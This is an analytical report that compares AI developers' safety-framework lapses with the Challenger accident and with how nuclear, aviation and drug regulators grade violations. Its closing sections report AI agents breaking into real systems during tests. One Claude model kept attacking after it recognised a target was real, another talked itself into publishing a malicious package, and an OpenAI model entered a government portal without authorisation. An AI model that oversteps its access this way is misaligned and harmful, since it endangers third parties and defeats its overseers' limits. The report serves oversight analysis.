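The 1984 justification left a margin of only about 5 per cent, and the damage in April 1985 was almost twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, told the Rogers Commission that the calculation had assumed the main ring would seal. He blamed the prelaunch leak test. In a low-pressure test, the putty that shielded the rings from heat could hide a ring that was not sealing.

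NASA raised the pressure of the test, but the higher pressure blew more holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the rings. After one increase, the share of flights with erosion or leakage at the nozzle joint rose from 12 to 56 per cent, and after another it reached 88 per cent.

A launch constraint is an open problem that staff must resolve or explain before the next launch. Mulloy waived this one six times in a row, and senior managers at NASA apparently never learned of it. In December 1985, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem, although it was still looking for a solution. When the Commission asked the Thiokol manager Brian Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before Challenger's launch, Marshall's tracking staff marked the problem as closed, which Mulloy said was a mistake.

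On the evening of January 27, with very cold weather expected, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F. Marshall's managers challenged their analysis, and four Thiokol managers reversed the recommendation after a private discussion. The joints were at 31°F when Challenger lifted off.

### How the standard moved

Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, summarises how the people responsible for the boosters came to accept more and more damage. Her account amounts to a cycle of four steps:

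1. A shuttle returns with damage that nobody had predicted.
2. Engineers find a likely cause and calculate that the seal still has a margin of safety.
3. The next shuttle returns safely, which seems to confirm the calculation.
4. Reviewers treat that amount of damage as normal, and compare the next anomaly with it instead of with the original standard.

Vaughan thinks the decision to accept the first damage mattered most, because it set the precedent for the later decisions. Each of these seemed small and reasonable, and the people involved didn't notice how far they had moved from their original standard.

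Several things made the warnings easy to discount. Clean flights followed some damaged ones, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. They took the cold of January 1985 for a freak event. Once erosion began to appear on every flight, they took the regular pattern as a sign that they understood the joint. NASA had also told Congress that the shuttle would largely pay for itself, so everyone knew that the schedule mattered. Engineers also needed numbers to support any recommendation, including a delay.

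Senior officials knew about the erosion but relied on the project's own staff to tell them how serious it was, a separate problem that Vaughan, in *System Effects*, calls structural secrecy. After the cold launch in January 1985, for example, an 18-page analysis reached the top review as a single chart that did not mention temperature.

Vaughan found that NASA's managers "abided by every NASA launch decision rule". In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she says she chose Challenger because it looked like a typical case of misconduct. But the engineers who opposed the final launch had themselves recommended earlier flights with known damage. The waivers that shocked the Commission were also part of a formal NASA process, as Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* explains in its summary of her book.

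"Every" is probably too strong. The Rogers Commission found that Marshall should have reported the launch constraint to a higher level and did not, and that nobody entered the 1981 erosion in the problem-tracking system. But these were failures to report, and Vaughan's claim is about launch decisions. NASA analysed, reviewed and formally approved each flight. An auditor who compared its conduct with its procedures would have found some missing reports, but could easily have missed the greater danger that the procedures allowed staff to approve ever more damage. Anthropic's yearly review of procedural compliance could miss a similar change in what its staff approve.

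### Pressure, dissent and hindsight

The main rival explanation holds managers more responsible. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the Commission's view that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and failed to prevent a predictable accident. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared the decisions to "a kind of Russian roulette", in which NASA lowered its standards a little after every lucky escape.

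Vaughan rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because a person playing it knows the danger, while NASA's staff believed their analysis. She points out that managers could have launched that afternoon, when the forecast was 40 to 50°F, if they had thought the morning unsafe. This is decent evidence that they were sincere, but people under pressure can sincerely believe what suits them. Vaughan accepts that the schedule affected everyone, including the engineers.

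Vaughan has more trouble explaining the dissenters. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in writing that a similar failure in a joint between segments could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". His colleague Robert Ebeling came to think that Thiokol should stop shipping motors, though he admitted he had not told the right people. So fewer people believed the seals were safe than Vaughan suggests. Her model explains well why NASA kept flying for years, but managers' power over engineers seems at least as important in explaining what happened on the final night.

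Hindsight is a problem for any account of this kind. Investigators knew which anomaly had destroyed the shuttle, while NASA's staff had to pick it out from the many that appeared on every mission. Most of the anomalies they accepted never led to a disaster. Anyone who looks back from an accident will usually find a warning that somebody accepted. Vaughan tried to avoid this problem by using documents from the time to reconstruct the decisions in the order people made them. Her method helps to show why the decisions made sense to insiders, but it cannot show how often normalization ends in disaster.

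The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 seemed to confirm Vaughan's theory. NASA had grown used to insulating foam breaking off the fuel tank, until a piece fatally damaged a wing. *History As Cause*, a chapter of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report, applied normalization of deviance to both accidents. But *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that Vaughan wrote most of that chapter, so it is not an independent test of her theory.

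### Do minor violations predict serious accidents?

Critics of AI developers sometimes treat small lapses as a sign of larger ones to come, as in the LessWrong post about Mythos Preview, where the question was whether Anthropic could follow its own checklist. The best-known version of this idea comes from Herbert Heinrich, a pioneer of workplace safety. In the 1930s he proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 near misses. Many safety managers concluded that they could prevent deaths by reducing minor accidents.

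In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, one critic said Heinrich had probably reported his data accurately, but the data were bad. Another critic, Taubitz, who was global safety director at General Motors in the late 1980s, noticed with his colleagues that the hazards that killed workers were unrelated to those that caused sprains and strains. Senior managers found this hard to accept because they believed in Heinrich's triangle, so the theory may have drawn attention away from the deadliest risks.

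Later research supports a weaker version of the idea. A study by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health found that less severe events at a mine help predict a later death there, according to ISHN's *The safety triangle*. Patrick Yorio, who led the study, considers the triangle useful but complicated. *Heinrich Revisited* also uses American mining data, and finds that less severe incidents can predict deaths in the following year, with significant caveats. Neither result shows that the 300:29:1 ratio holds everywhere, or that a company can prevent deaths by reducing whichever minor injuries are easiest to reduce.

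These studies also cover injuries, not missed paperwork, so they are little help in judging whether a late report predicts a catastrophe. The General Motors example suggests that a small event is a better warning of a large one when both have the same cause. O-ring erosion was a good warning because complete failure of the same seal would destroy the shuttle. By that standard, Anthropic's three-day delay in 2024 is weak evidence about the chance of a disaster, although it may show how well the company keeps track of its duties. The weak elicitation Anthropic disclosed at the same time is more worrying, because it could hide a dangerous ability. An agent that escapes a test environment without doing harm is closer still to Heinrich's near misses.

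### Do AI developers fit the model?

Several writers have applied the history of Challenger to AI. *Reflections on safety*, published on the OECD's AI policy site in 2024, argued that developers of general-purpose AI could learn from the disaster. In December 2025, Willison recommended Johann Rehberger's essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger is concerned that companies treat the output of language models as trustworthy although it is unpredictable and attackers can sometimes control it. Willison also wondered whether prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, would have to cause serious economic harm before anyone cared about it.

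They describe a real temptation, but a company that has always taken a risk has not necessarily loosened a standard. A case fits Vaughan's model only if an organization repeatedly departs from a standard, each departure ends safely, and the standard then becomes looser.

| Case | Repeated departure? | Safe result? | Looser standard afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2024 lapses | Not shown | Yes, as far as anyone knows | Yes, for three of the four |
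| Anthropic's recurring training error | Yes | No known serious harm | No evidence of it |
| OpenAI's agents before the Hugging Face attack | Yes | Mostly, until July 2026 | No known change to a written rule |
| OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | Alleged once, though later models raised the same question | No known harm from that model | OpenAI announced its narrower reading at release, before there was a result |
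| Anthropic's judgements about automated research | Growing doubts, but no clear departure | No known catastrophe | Unclear |

The 2024 lapses come close to normalization of deviance, because Anthropic relaxed three of the rules it had broken. But it disclosed only one set of lapses, not a series, and its reasons for the changes did not rely on the lapses having been harmless. The resemblance to NASA would be much stronger if Anthropic had argued that longer gaps between evaluations were acceptable because the late round had done no harm.

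Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) describes a training error that recurred across several Claude models and made their written reasoning a less reliable guide to their intentions. Anthropic itself disclosed the error, and Redwood Research cautions that the error may not represent the company's safety work as a whole. Although the error recurred, the account does not show that Anthropic came to regard it as acceptable.

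OpenAI's decision to let the June test run continue resembles NASA's decision to keep flying. But staff made repairs after the more serious break-in that followed, so they had not simply accepted it as normal. A failure to understand the danger explains the missed warnings at least as well as a shifting standard does. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the order of events does not match Vaughan's model. If OpenAI loosened its rule, it did so the first time the rule applied, not because earlier exceptions had turned out well.

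Anthropic's judgements about automated research may be the case to watch most closely. Vaughan's idea of deviance includes technical results outside what engineers expected, even when nobody has broken a rule. Anthropic became less confident that its models were below the automated research threshold, first with Claude Opus 4.6 and then with Mythos Preview, but still placed both below it. This looks a little like NASA accepting more O-ring erosion with each flight. Anthropic has since changed the threshold.

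NASA's warnings became shorter and milder as they moved up the organisation, whereas Anthropic published its growing doubts. Anthropic also gathered new evidence about each model instead of relying on the fact that the previous one had caused no disaster. The comparison would be stronger if Anthropic began to cite the safe release of earlier models as a reason to accept weaker evidence about the next.

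### What record would settle the question

An investigator would need a record covering several models to confirm normalization of deviance at a developer. For each departure, the record would have to show the limit then in force, the written reason for accepting the departure, what happened next and any later change to the limit. Suppose a developer finished its tests three days late, then ten, then thirty. This would be normalization of deviance if staff justified each longer delay by pointing to the harmless one before it, and the company then extended its deadline because the earlier delays had caused no harm.

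A developer's record would count against normalization of deviance if the developer kept its limit and fixed the cause of the departures, if departures became rarer, or if the developer relaxed a rule because of new evidence that would have justified the change even without a run of good luck. A string of unrelated mistakes would suggest carelessness, which is also dangerous but needs a different remedy.

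A record of departures from a safety framework must also include the models with no departures. On the night before the Challenger launch, NASA and Thiokol compared temperatures only for flights with damaged O-rings, and saw no clear pattern. When the Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or warmer. Critics who collect only a developer's lapses can make the same mistake, because they cannot tell whether lapses are becoming more common without also counting the models that had none.

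Developers publish only part of this information. OpenAI has described the alerts that came before the Hugging Face attack, for example, but an investigator would also need to know how staff handled similar alerts that weren't followed by an incident. Even a complete record of formal exceptions might not be enough, because staff can stop asking for exceptions once they consider a problem normal or closed. Challenger's last flight had no recorded waiver for the O-ring constraint.

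## How nuclear, aviation and drug regulators grade violations

Regulators of reactors, aircraft and drug factories grade the severity of a company's violations themselves, and the grade determines how they respond. By contrast, NASA's own staff judged how serious each damaged O-ring was, and in 2024 Anthropic itself judged that its four lapses posed minimal risk.

Nuclear, aviation and drug regulators can give a company the worst grade even when nobody was hurt, because the grades depend largely on what could have happened. Deliberate violations and false records also rank high, since regulators rely on companies' records to discover many other problems. These principles could help in grading violations by AI developers, because California's SB 53 ties penalties to severity without explaining how to rank severity. But nuclear regulators calculate their grades with risk models that don't exist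 for AI, and all three systems depend on inspectors who can enter facilities and read the records.

### Colours for reactor risk

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American power reactors. It grades most failings by colour, according to how much they raised the risk of an accident. It uses a separate scale of severity levels for violations that a risk estimate cannot capture, such as lying to the agency.

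The NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026), in effect since May 18, sets out how inspectors assign colours to findings. They grade what the company did wrong, not the resulting equipment failure. If a safety pump fails because the company never wrote a proper maintenance procedure, the finding is the missing procedure. A failure that was not the company's fault gets no colour, however dangerous it is, and the NRC deals with it in other ways, such as writing a new rule. An AI regulator using this approach would presumably treat a developer that followed every step and still released a dangerous model the same way.

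Inspectors first screen out minor failings, which get no colour. Analysts can estimate how much each more serious failing added to the reactor's core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that badly damage the fuel.

| Colour | Safety significance | Added core damage frequency, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | Low | Above 1 in 1,000,000, up to 1 in 100,000 |
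| Yellow | Moderate | Above 1 in 100,000, up to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | High | Above 1 in 10,000 |

The limits are ten times stricter for accidents that would release a large amount of radioactive material early on.

A failing's grade depends on how long it lasts as well as how dangerous it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor's normal core damage frequency is 2 in 100,000 per year and rises to 20 in 100,000 while a pump is out of order, an increase of 18 in 100,000. If the pump is out for a full year, the failing is Red. If it is out for 30 days, analysts multiply the increase by 30/365 and get about 1.5 in 100,000, which is Yellow. Three days gives about 1.5 in 1,000,000, which is still White. A short lapse is therefore not automatically minor. Anthropic's three-day delay was minor mainly because its models were probably far from dangerous.

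The NRC calls this approach "risk-informed", meaning that staff also consider evidence they cannot quantify. A panel reviews any finding that might be worse than Green, and the agency aims to finish within 255 days of identifying the problem.

A company can receive a finding without breaking any regulation. The NRC notes that findings may include failures to meet standards a company set for itself. An AI safety framework is a standard of this kind, so there is precedent for an outside body grading a company against its own promises.

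Inspectors can also drop an issue when the requirement is ambiguous, resolving the question would take a lot of work, and any violation would have very low safety significance. Some disputes about the wording of AI frameworks deserve this treatment. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex probably doesn't, because if OpenAI's critics are right, the company ran a potentially dangerous model without a protection it had promised.

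### Severity levels for obstruction and wilfulness

Under the NRC's Enforcement Policy, coloured findings do not normally lead to fines. The agency usually reserves fines for violations on its other scale, which runs from Severity Level IV up to Severity Level I. In *Proposed Revisions to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Policy*, Chairman Wright voted for a revised draft of the policy with some edits. The Commission approved the revision in November 2025 (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*), and it took effect on February 27, 2026 (NRC, 2026).

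The draft lists four things that staff consider:

- whether the violation caused actual harm, such as a release of radiation
- whether it created a credible way for serious harm to happen
- whether it affected the NRC's ability to oversee the company
- whether it was wilful, which includes careless disregard for the rules as well as deliberate violations

Level I covers violations that caused, or could have caused, serious consequences. Level II covers those with significant actual or potential consequences, and Level III those with moderate ones. Level IV violations are less serious but still more than minor. The regulator takes no enforcement action over minor violations, but the company must correct them.

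Potential harm counts at every level. For example, a violation is Level III if it left a safety system unable to prevent a serious event for a relatively short time, Level II if it did so for an extended period, and Level I if the system failed when it was needed.

A false or missing report can be graded as a severe violation even if the plant was safe. If company officials impeded a particular NRC decision, staff ask whether the agency would otherwise have decided differently. If it probably would have, the violation is typically Level III or more severe. If not, it is typically Level IV. Wilful violations are also typically Level III or more severe. A late report may be graded less severely than a missing one.

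Repetition mostly affects how the regulator responds. The NRC normally records a Level IV violation without a formal citation if the company fixes it, but it may issue a citation if the violation was wilful or if the fix for an earlier violation should have prevented it. A minor violation becomes more than minor if the company wilfully refuses to correct it.

The NRC also sensibly considers what a company knew when it failed to make a required report. It normally does not cite a company for failing to report something the company was unaware of, but it normally does cite one that knew the facts and failed to recognise that it had to report them. Anthropic's 30-day deadline for internal models, by contrast, starts only when the company determines that a model is in scope. Under the NRC's approach, what Anthropic's staff knew about Claude Mythos Preview would matter more than the date of that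 determination.

### The cavity at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a football-sized cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracks and eaten away the carbon steel. According to the NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014), only a stainless steel lining about 9.5 millimetres thick remained there, and it was never meant to hold the pressure. The lining held and there was no accident, but if it had burst, the reactor would have lost coolant and the plant would have needed its emergency systems.

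The NRC still rated the case red, its most serious colour. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had not properly followed its own programmes for controlling corrosion and correcting problems, which allowed the leak to continue undetected for a long time. In *Final Significance Determination for a Red Finding* (2003), NRC staff estimated that this failing had added more than 1 in 10,000 per year to the risk of core damage.

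That estimate was quite uncertain. FirstEnergy thought the cavity had grown by an average of 2 inches a year. Experiments under similar conditions had produced growth of up to 7 inches a year, and the NRC used that figure as its upper bound. FirstEnergy objected that 7 inches was a worst case, not a realistic average. The NRC replied that too little was known about the process to choose a most likely rate, so it had calculated with both a high and a low rate. FirstEnergy did not contest the Red finding.

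Two years later, the NRC proposed $5.45 million in penalties. Its *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (2005) divides the total as follows.

| Violation | Grade | Proposed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Running the reactor with a leak in the cooling system | Associated with the Red finding | $5,000,000 |
| Wilfully keeping records that said workers had cleaned and inspected the whole lid | Level I | $110,000 |
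| Wilfully closing reports of acid deposits without finding their cause | Level II | $110,000 |
| Wilfully failing to clean and inspect the whole lid | Level II | $110,000 |
| Wilfully giving the NRC inaccurate answers about the condition of the plant | Level I | $120,000 |

The NRC graded the false record of the cleaning as more serious than the failure to clean. It explained that if it had known about the leak, it would have issued an order to the company and acted immediately to shut the plant down. The false records and answers hid a violation and also helped keep the reactor running with a growing hole in its lid.

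Intent also affected the grades, which ranged from the top of the scale to the bottom for violations of the rule on accurate information. The notice cites two violations of that rule that were not wilful. The NRC put one at Level III and the other at Level IV, and fined the company for neither.

Most of the total fine was for running the reactor with the leak, and the NRC considered how much FirstEnergy had gained by doing so when it set the amount. The legal maximum for that violation was about $75 million, but the agency asked for much less because it wanted to deter rather than punish, and because the long shutdown had already cost the company a great deal. In 2006, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary also agreed to pay $28 million in penalties, restitution and community projects to defer a criminal prosecution.

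Davis-Besse is a useful precedent for AI because it involved both a procedural and a substantive breach. FirstEnergy skipped required work and ran a reactor that was in fact unsafe. Regulators could prove the reactor was unsafe by inspecting the hole in its vessel head, but outsiders have nothing comparable to inspect for most AI models.

### Correction or penalty at the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversees American airlines, pilots and mechanics, first chooses among three types of response set out in its main enforcement manual, Order 2150.3C. In a compliance action, the FAA and whoever made the mistake agree on a fix, such as retraining or a better procedure. An administrative action is a formal warning or a letter requiring correction. Legal enforcement can mean a fine, or the suspension or loss of the certificate a pilot or airline needs to operate.

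The FAA's choice between correction and legal enforcement depends heavily on the violator's attitude and the risk to safety. The agency generally tries to correct honest mistakes, such as those caused by a confusing procedure or a lack of training. Under *Order 8000.373C*, its strongest concern is for deviations that are intentional or reckless, or that otherwise "present an unacceptable risk to safety", and legal enforcement is appropriate for these. For example, the FAA might send a mechanic for training if he missed an inspection because he misread a new manual, but he could lose his certificate if he signed the form without looking at the aircraft.

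When the FAA seeks a penalty, it ranks the violation at one of three severity levels, based on how much danger that type of violation generally creates, whether or not an accident occurred. It then considers whether the conduct was careless, reckless or intentional. The severity level and type of conduct together determine a range of penalties, and staff adjust within that range for other factors, such as past violations. A careless but dangerous violation can therefore bring a heavier penalty than a deliberate one that created little risk, though the FAA treats any given violation more severely if it was deliberate.

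Regulators can move from correction towards punishment when violations are repeated or concealed. A company that does not complete an agreed fix can face legal enforcement for the original violation. Under FAA regulations, falsifying a pilot's logbook is enough by itself to justify suspending or revoking a certificate. The FAA has good reason to be strict about false records, because its inspectors cannot watch every repair and often have only the signed record to rely on.

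The FAA also reduces a penalty for corrective action that goes beyond the legal minimum, corrects the violation and is designed to prevent future ones. By that standard, Anthropic could get credit for tracking gaps in elicitation after its 2024 lapses, because this addresses the cause of the weak evaluations. It would not get credit for doubling the time between evaluations, which only makes the deadline easier to meet.

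The FAA's line between correction and penalty is partly a policy choice. The American Association of Airport Executives reports in *FAA Establishes New Policy Aimed at Increasing Enforcement Actions* that the FAA used to resolve many cases against drone operators informally. Since January 2026, the agency has had to take enforcement action when a drone flight endangers the public, violates airspace restrictions or furthers another crime. The FAA decided that education was no longer a sufficient response, although these flights did not become more dangerous that month.

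### Drugs that are adulterated but sound

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grades an inspection as a whole. After inspecting a factory, FDA investigators can give the company a Form 483, which lists conditions that they think may violate the law. The form does not grade each condition. The FDA later puts the inspection into one of three classes.

| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No Action Indicated | The investigators found nothing objectionable, or nothing that justifies further action |
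| Voluntary Action Indicated | They found problems, but the FDA leaves the company to correct them |
| Official Action Indicated | The FDA recommends regulatory action |

Official action can start with a warning letter. The FDA can also block imports from the factory, refuse to approve new drugs made there, or ask a court to seize products or stop production.

The law behind these inspections is much stricter than the three classes suggest. Under a 1962 amendment to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a drug is "adulterated" if its maker's methods, facilities or controls do not conform to current good manufacturing practice, which includes cleaning equipment, checking ingredients, training staff and keeping records of each batch. If a company breaks these rules, its drug is legally adulterated even if every tablet is pure and contains the right dose. The FDA says this kind of adulteration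 does not necessarily mean there is anything wrong with the drug.

Drug manufacturers cannot ensure quality by testing the finished product alone. The FDA gives the example of a manufacturer that tests 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. Testing destroys the tablets, so the manufacturer cannot test them all, and the sample could easily miss a contaminated part of the batch. Patients therefore depend on the process that made the other 1,999,900 tablets.

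AI evaluations have a similar weakness, since testers can try only a tiny share of the prompts that users might enter. The problem is in one way worse for AI, because a manufacturer can take a fairly representative sample of tablets, while an attacker will look for the prompts that testers missed. This is a good reason to care about how a developer tested a model as well as the result.

The adulteration rule also removes the legal distinction between procedural and substantive breaches. A drug company cannot defend itself by saying that it missed a step but the product was fine, because the missed step itself makes the product illegal. If a similar law applied to AI, a critic would only have to show that the developer had released a model without a required test, not that the model had crossed a threshold.

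Such a rule would be too harsh if the FDA applied it without discretion. It would treat a trivial gap in the records like a contaminated production line, and removing a sound drug from the market can hurt patients who need it. The FDA's three classes soften the rule in practice, because the agency can call a drug legally adulterated and still leave the company to fix a small problem.

Violating the Act is normally a misdemeanour, even without intent, but becomes a felony if the offender has a previous conviction or intended to defraud or mislead. Since 2012, if a factory's owner delays, denies or limits an inspection, or refuses to let inspectors in, the Act has also classed the factory's drugs as adulterated, the same category it uses for badly made drugs.

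### Europe's three grades

European drug inspectors grade individual deficiencies using definitions in the European Medicines Agency's compilation of inspection procedures. A deficiency is critical if it has produced a harmful product or creates a significant risk of producing one. It is major if it may lead to a product that does not match its official authorisation, shows a serious departure from good manufacturing practice, or involves a failure to follow proper procedures for releasing a batch. Inspectors classify all remaining deficiencies as "other".

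Several "other" deficiencies can together amount to a major one. This is a reasonable way to treat small lapses, because inspectors can conclude that a factory with twenty missing signatures does not control its own process, even if they cannot show that each missing signature predicts a disaster.

The lowest grade, "other", also includes deficiencies that inspectors lack enough information to rank higher, so it does not necessarily mean that a problem was harmless. When Anthropic graded its own lapses, it had no category that included problems of unknown severity, and it called them all minimal risk.

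European inspectorates also belong to an international body, the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, whose guidance treats fraud and falsified data as critical. An inspector who finds that a company invented test results can grade the violation as critical without showing that any batch was harmful. Once a company has falsified some of its results, inspectors cannot rely on the rest.

### Four AI cases on the regulators' scales

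No regulator has graded the AI cases this way. The table applies the three systems' criteria to them, and the grades are rough. For drugs, it uses the European grades because the FDA classifies whole inspections.

| Case | NRC severity level | FAA response | European drug grade | What would make it worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's evaluations finished three days late | Minor | Compliance action | Other | A model close to a threshold, or repeated delays |
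| Anthropic's weakly run evaluations | IV | Compliance action | Major | Proof that staff knew the results were misleading |
| OpenAI's missing risk tiers | IV | Administrative action | Other | Proof that OpenAI hid a tier that would have changed an official decision |
| OpenAI's allegedly missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | III, if OpenAI breached its framework | Administrative action or legal enforcement | Major | Proof that the model was over the threshold, or that OpenAI knew its reading was wrong |

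None of the four caused any known harm, so the grades depend on the other criteria. The three-day delay is easy to grade because it could not have done much damage and nobody has suggested it was deliberate.

The systems differ most in how they would treat the weak evaluations. An NRC inspector would ask what they could have led to, which is probably not much, because Anthropic's 2024 models were well short of the threshold. A European drug inspector would be more worried that the company had relied on a poor test to approve a release. The drug inspector's approach seems better here, because the NRC's would partly rely on the evaluations' own results to excuse their weakness. The FAA would probably prefer to correct the lapse rather than punish it, since it looks like a mistake.

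OpenAI's missing tiers are hard to grade because nobody outside the company knows whether staff determined them. The NRC would ask whether the missing information changed a decision by the regulator. No American regulator has to approve an AI model before release, so there was hardly a decision to change, and this keeps the grade low. That is perverse, because the same omission gets a lower grade where oversight is weaker. A better test for AI would be whether users, researchers or officials could have acted differently if they had known the tier. By that test, the lapse looks minor for cyber offence, where readers can infer the tier from OpenAI's published level, but Level IV is fairer for loss of control, where they cannot.

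OpenAI still left out the tiers after the accusation, which makes the omission somewhat worse. The FAA has less reason to settle a matter informally when a company keeps omitting something after a complaint, unless the company was never required to include it.

The grade for GPT-5.3-Codex depends on an unproven breach. If OpenAI did need the misalignment safeguards, it ran the model without a working protection against a potentially serious event. That resembles the NRC's example of a safety system being out of action, which is Level III for a short period and Level II for a long one. OpenAI has not said how long it used the model without adequate safeguards, so Level III may be too lenient.

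Intent is the other open question. OpenAI did not conceal the gap, which it disclosed on the day of release. On the public evidence, it seems too harsh to describe the company's failure to check its own rules in time as careless disregard, which the NRC treats as wilful, because an ambiguous clause is easy to miss. Regulators often give credit for disclosure, but disclosure does not change what the safeguards would have prevented.

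### No numbers for a colour

The table has no colours because nobody could calculate them. To estimate the risk of core damage, engineers list the ways a reactor could lose its cooling. They then estimate how often each pump, valve or operator would fail, partly from decades of operating records, and combine the results in a model. When something breaks, they can change one number in the model and see how much the estimated risk rises.

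AI has no agreed list of routes from a missing safeguard to a catastrophe, and hardly any records of how often each step succeeds. An analyst might multiply the chance that a model has a dangerous ability, the chance that an attacker gets past its remaining protections and the chance that the attack then works. If each estimate has a tenfold range, the product has a thousandfold range, which could stretch from Green to Red on the NRC's scale. The uncertainty at Davis-Besse was much narrower, with disputed growth rates of 2 and 7 inches a year.

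AI models also lack an accepted baseline for risk. The NRC measures the increase above a reactor's normal risk, but estimates of an AI model's normal risk differ by far more than any single lapse is likely to add.

A regulator could still use severity levels, because words such as "serious" and "moderate" do not require a calculation. But the grade would depend on who assigns it, and a developer and its critics could sincerely grade the same breach two levels apart. Even the NRC, which has far better data, moved its rules on minor failings into a more structured process in 2026, partly to reduce subjective judgement.

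The drug rule doesn't require this calculation, since an inspector only has to find that the company broke good manufacturing practice. But regulators write the rules of good manufacturing practice, while each AI developer writes its own framework. If a missed step made a model illegal to release, developers would have a strong reason to promise fewer steps, so someone else would have to set at least a minimum list of tests and safeguards. That list should be short at first, because nobody has the decades of experience with AI that drug regulators used to work out which steps matter.

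### No inspector in the building

The NRC has resident inspectors at reactor sites. After Davis-Besse, it decided that permanent staff should cover at least 90 per cent of these posts, and it now audits every three years how well companies keep their commitments to it. The nearest equivalent in AI is the group of METR employees working inside Anthropic, but they are there at the company's invitation and cannot fine it or order it to do anything.

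Inspectors with access can still miss a problem. In 2001, the NRC asked plants to inspect the part of the lid that was later found to be leaking at Davis-Besse. The plant's operator asked to wait until the next refuelling, and the agency agreed. A task force later concluded that the NRC had failed to put together information it already had. Clogged filters and large acid deposits had been warning signs for years. The agency may have fewer chances to notice such signs in future. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, changes approved in 2026 reflect a cut of about 38 per cent in resources for safety inspections.

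But once the cavity was discovered, access allowed the NRC to grade the case properly. Investigators could compare the cleaning records with the lid, and FirstEnergy's answers with what its employees knew. Without that access, the NRC might have had a Red finding for poor maintenance and no proof that anyone had lied.

The lack of inspectors' access to AI developers matters most for detecting concealment and intent, which regulators grade severely and a system card is unlikely to reveal. An inspector could read OpenAI's records to find out whether the company assigned Astra a tier for loss of control. If a drug company kept FDA inspectors out, its products would legally count as adulterated, while California's Attorney General has had to rely on subpoenas to OpenAI.

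## Self-reported and externally alleged lapses compared

Without inspectors, the public learns of an AI developer's lapses either from the developer or from outsiders' allegations. No developer has admitted to a substantive breach of its framework, but most known outside allegations are also about procedure. Developers have also disclosed serious incidents, including two that in 2026 reported break-ins the victims had not noticed.

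Both disclosures came after OpenAI admitted on July 21 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three organisations. OpenAI looked further back and found that one of its agents had got into an Australian government website.

### Anthropic's search of its records

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on July 23, of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Claude broke into real systems in six of them. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular,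 the security company that provided the test environment.

The six runs involved three models:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company, took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised each time that the system was real, but did not stop for that reason.
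- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on the public registry for the Python programming language. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose login details the model stole and used.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the target was real.

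Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations on the first day of the search and found all three incidents by the second. It notified the affected organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The response was quick, but the earliest incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about three months. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not detected anything.

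Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. This fits the research model, which had been misled about its situation and stopped when it understood. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which carried on. Mythos 5 is also a difficult case, because it reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet and then persuaded itself that the internet was fake. These objections are possible only because Anthropic published the details.

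The company promised to monitor its tests more closely and check outside suppliers more strictly. It also said it was discussing a review by METR, which would have access to all the transcripts and could show whether the company's own search had missed anything. According to an AI-generated OECD summary, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), the incidents also led to a temporary halt in training.

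### The Medicare portal

On June 19, Australian time, an experimental OpenAI model was researching public spending on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. It had trouble finding the figures, so it got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

A government minister later tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the timeline. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12. OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs the portal, 29 days later, on September 10. It emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and agency staff began to deal with the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. The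 prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

The delay mattered because the government did not know about the flaw in its portal for those 29 days, and anyone else who found it could have used it too. OpenAI wrote in the email that its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability on September 15.

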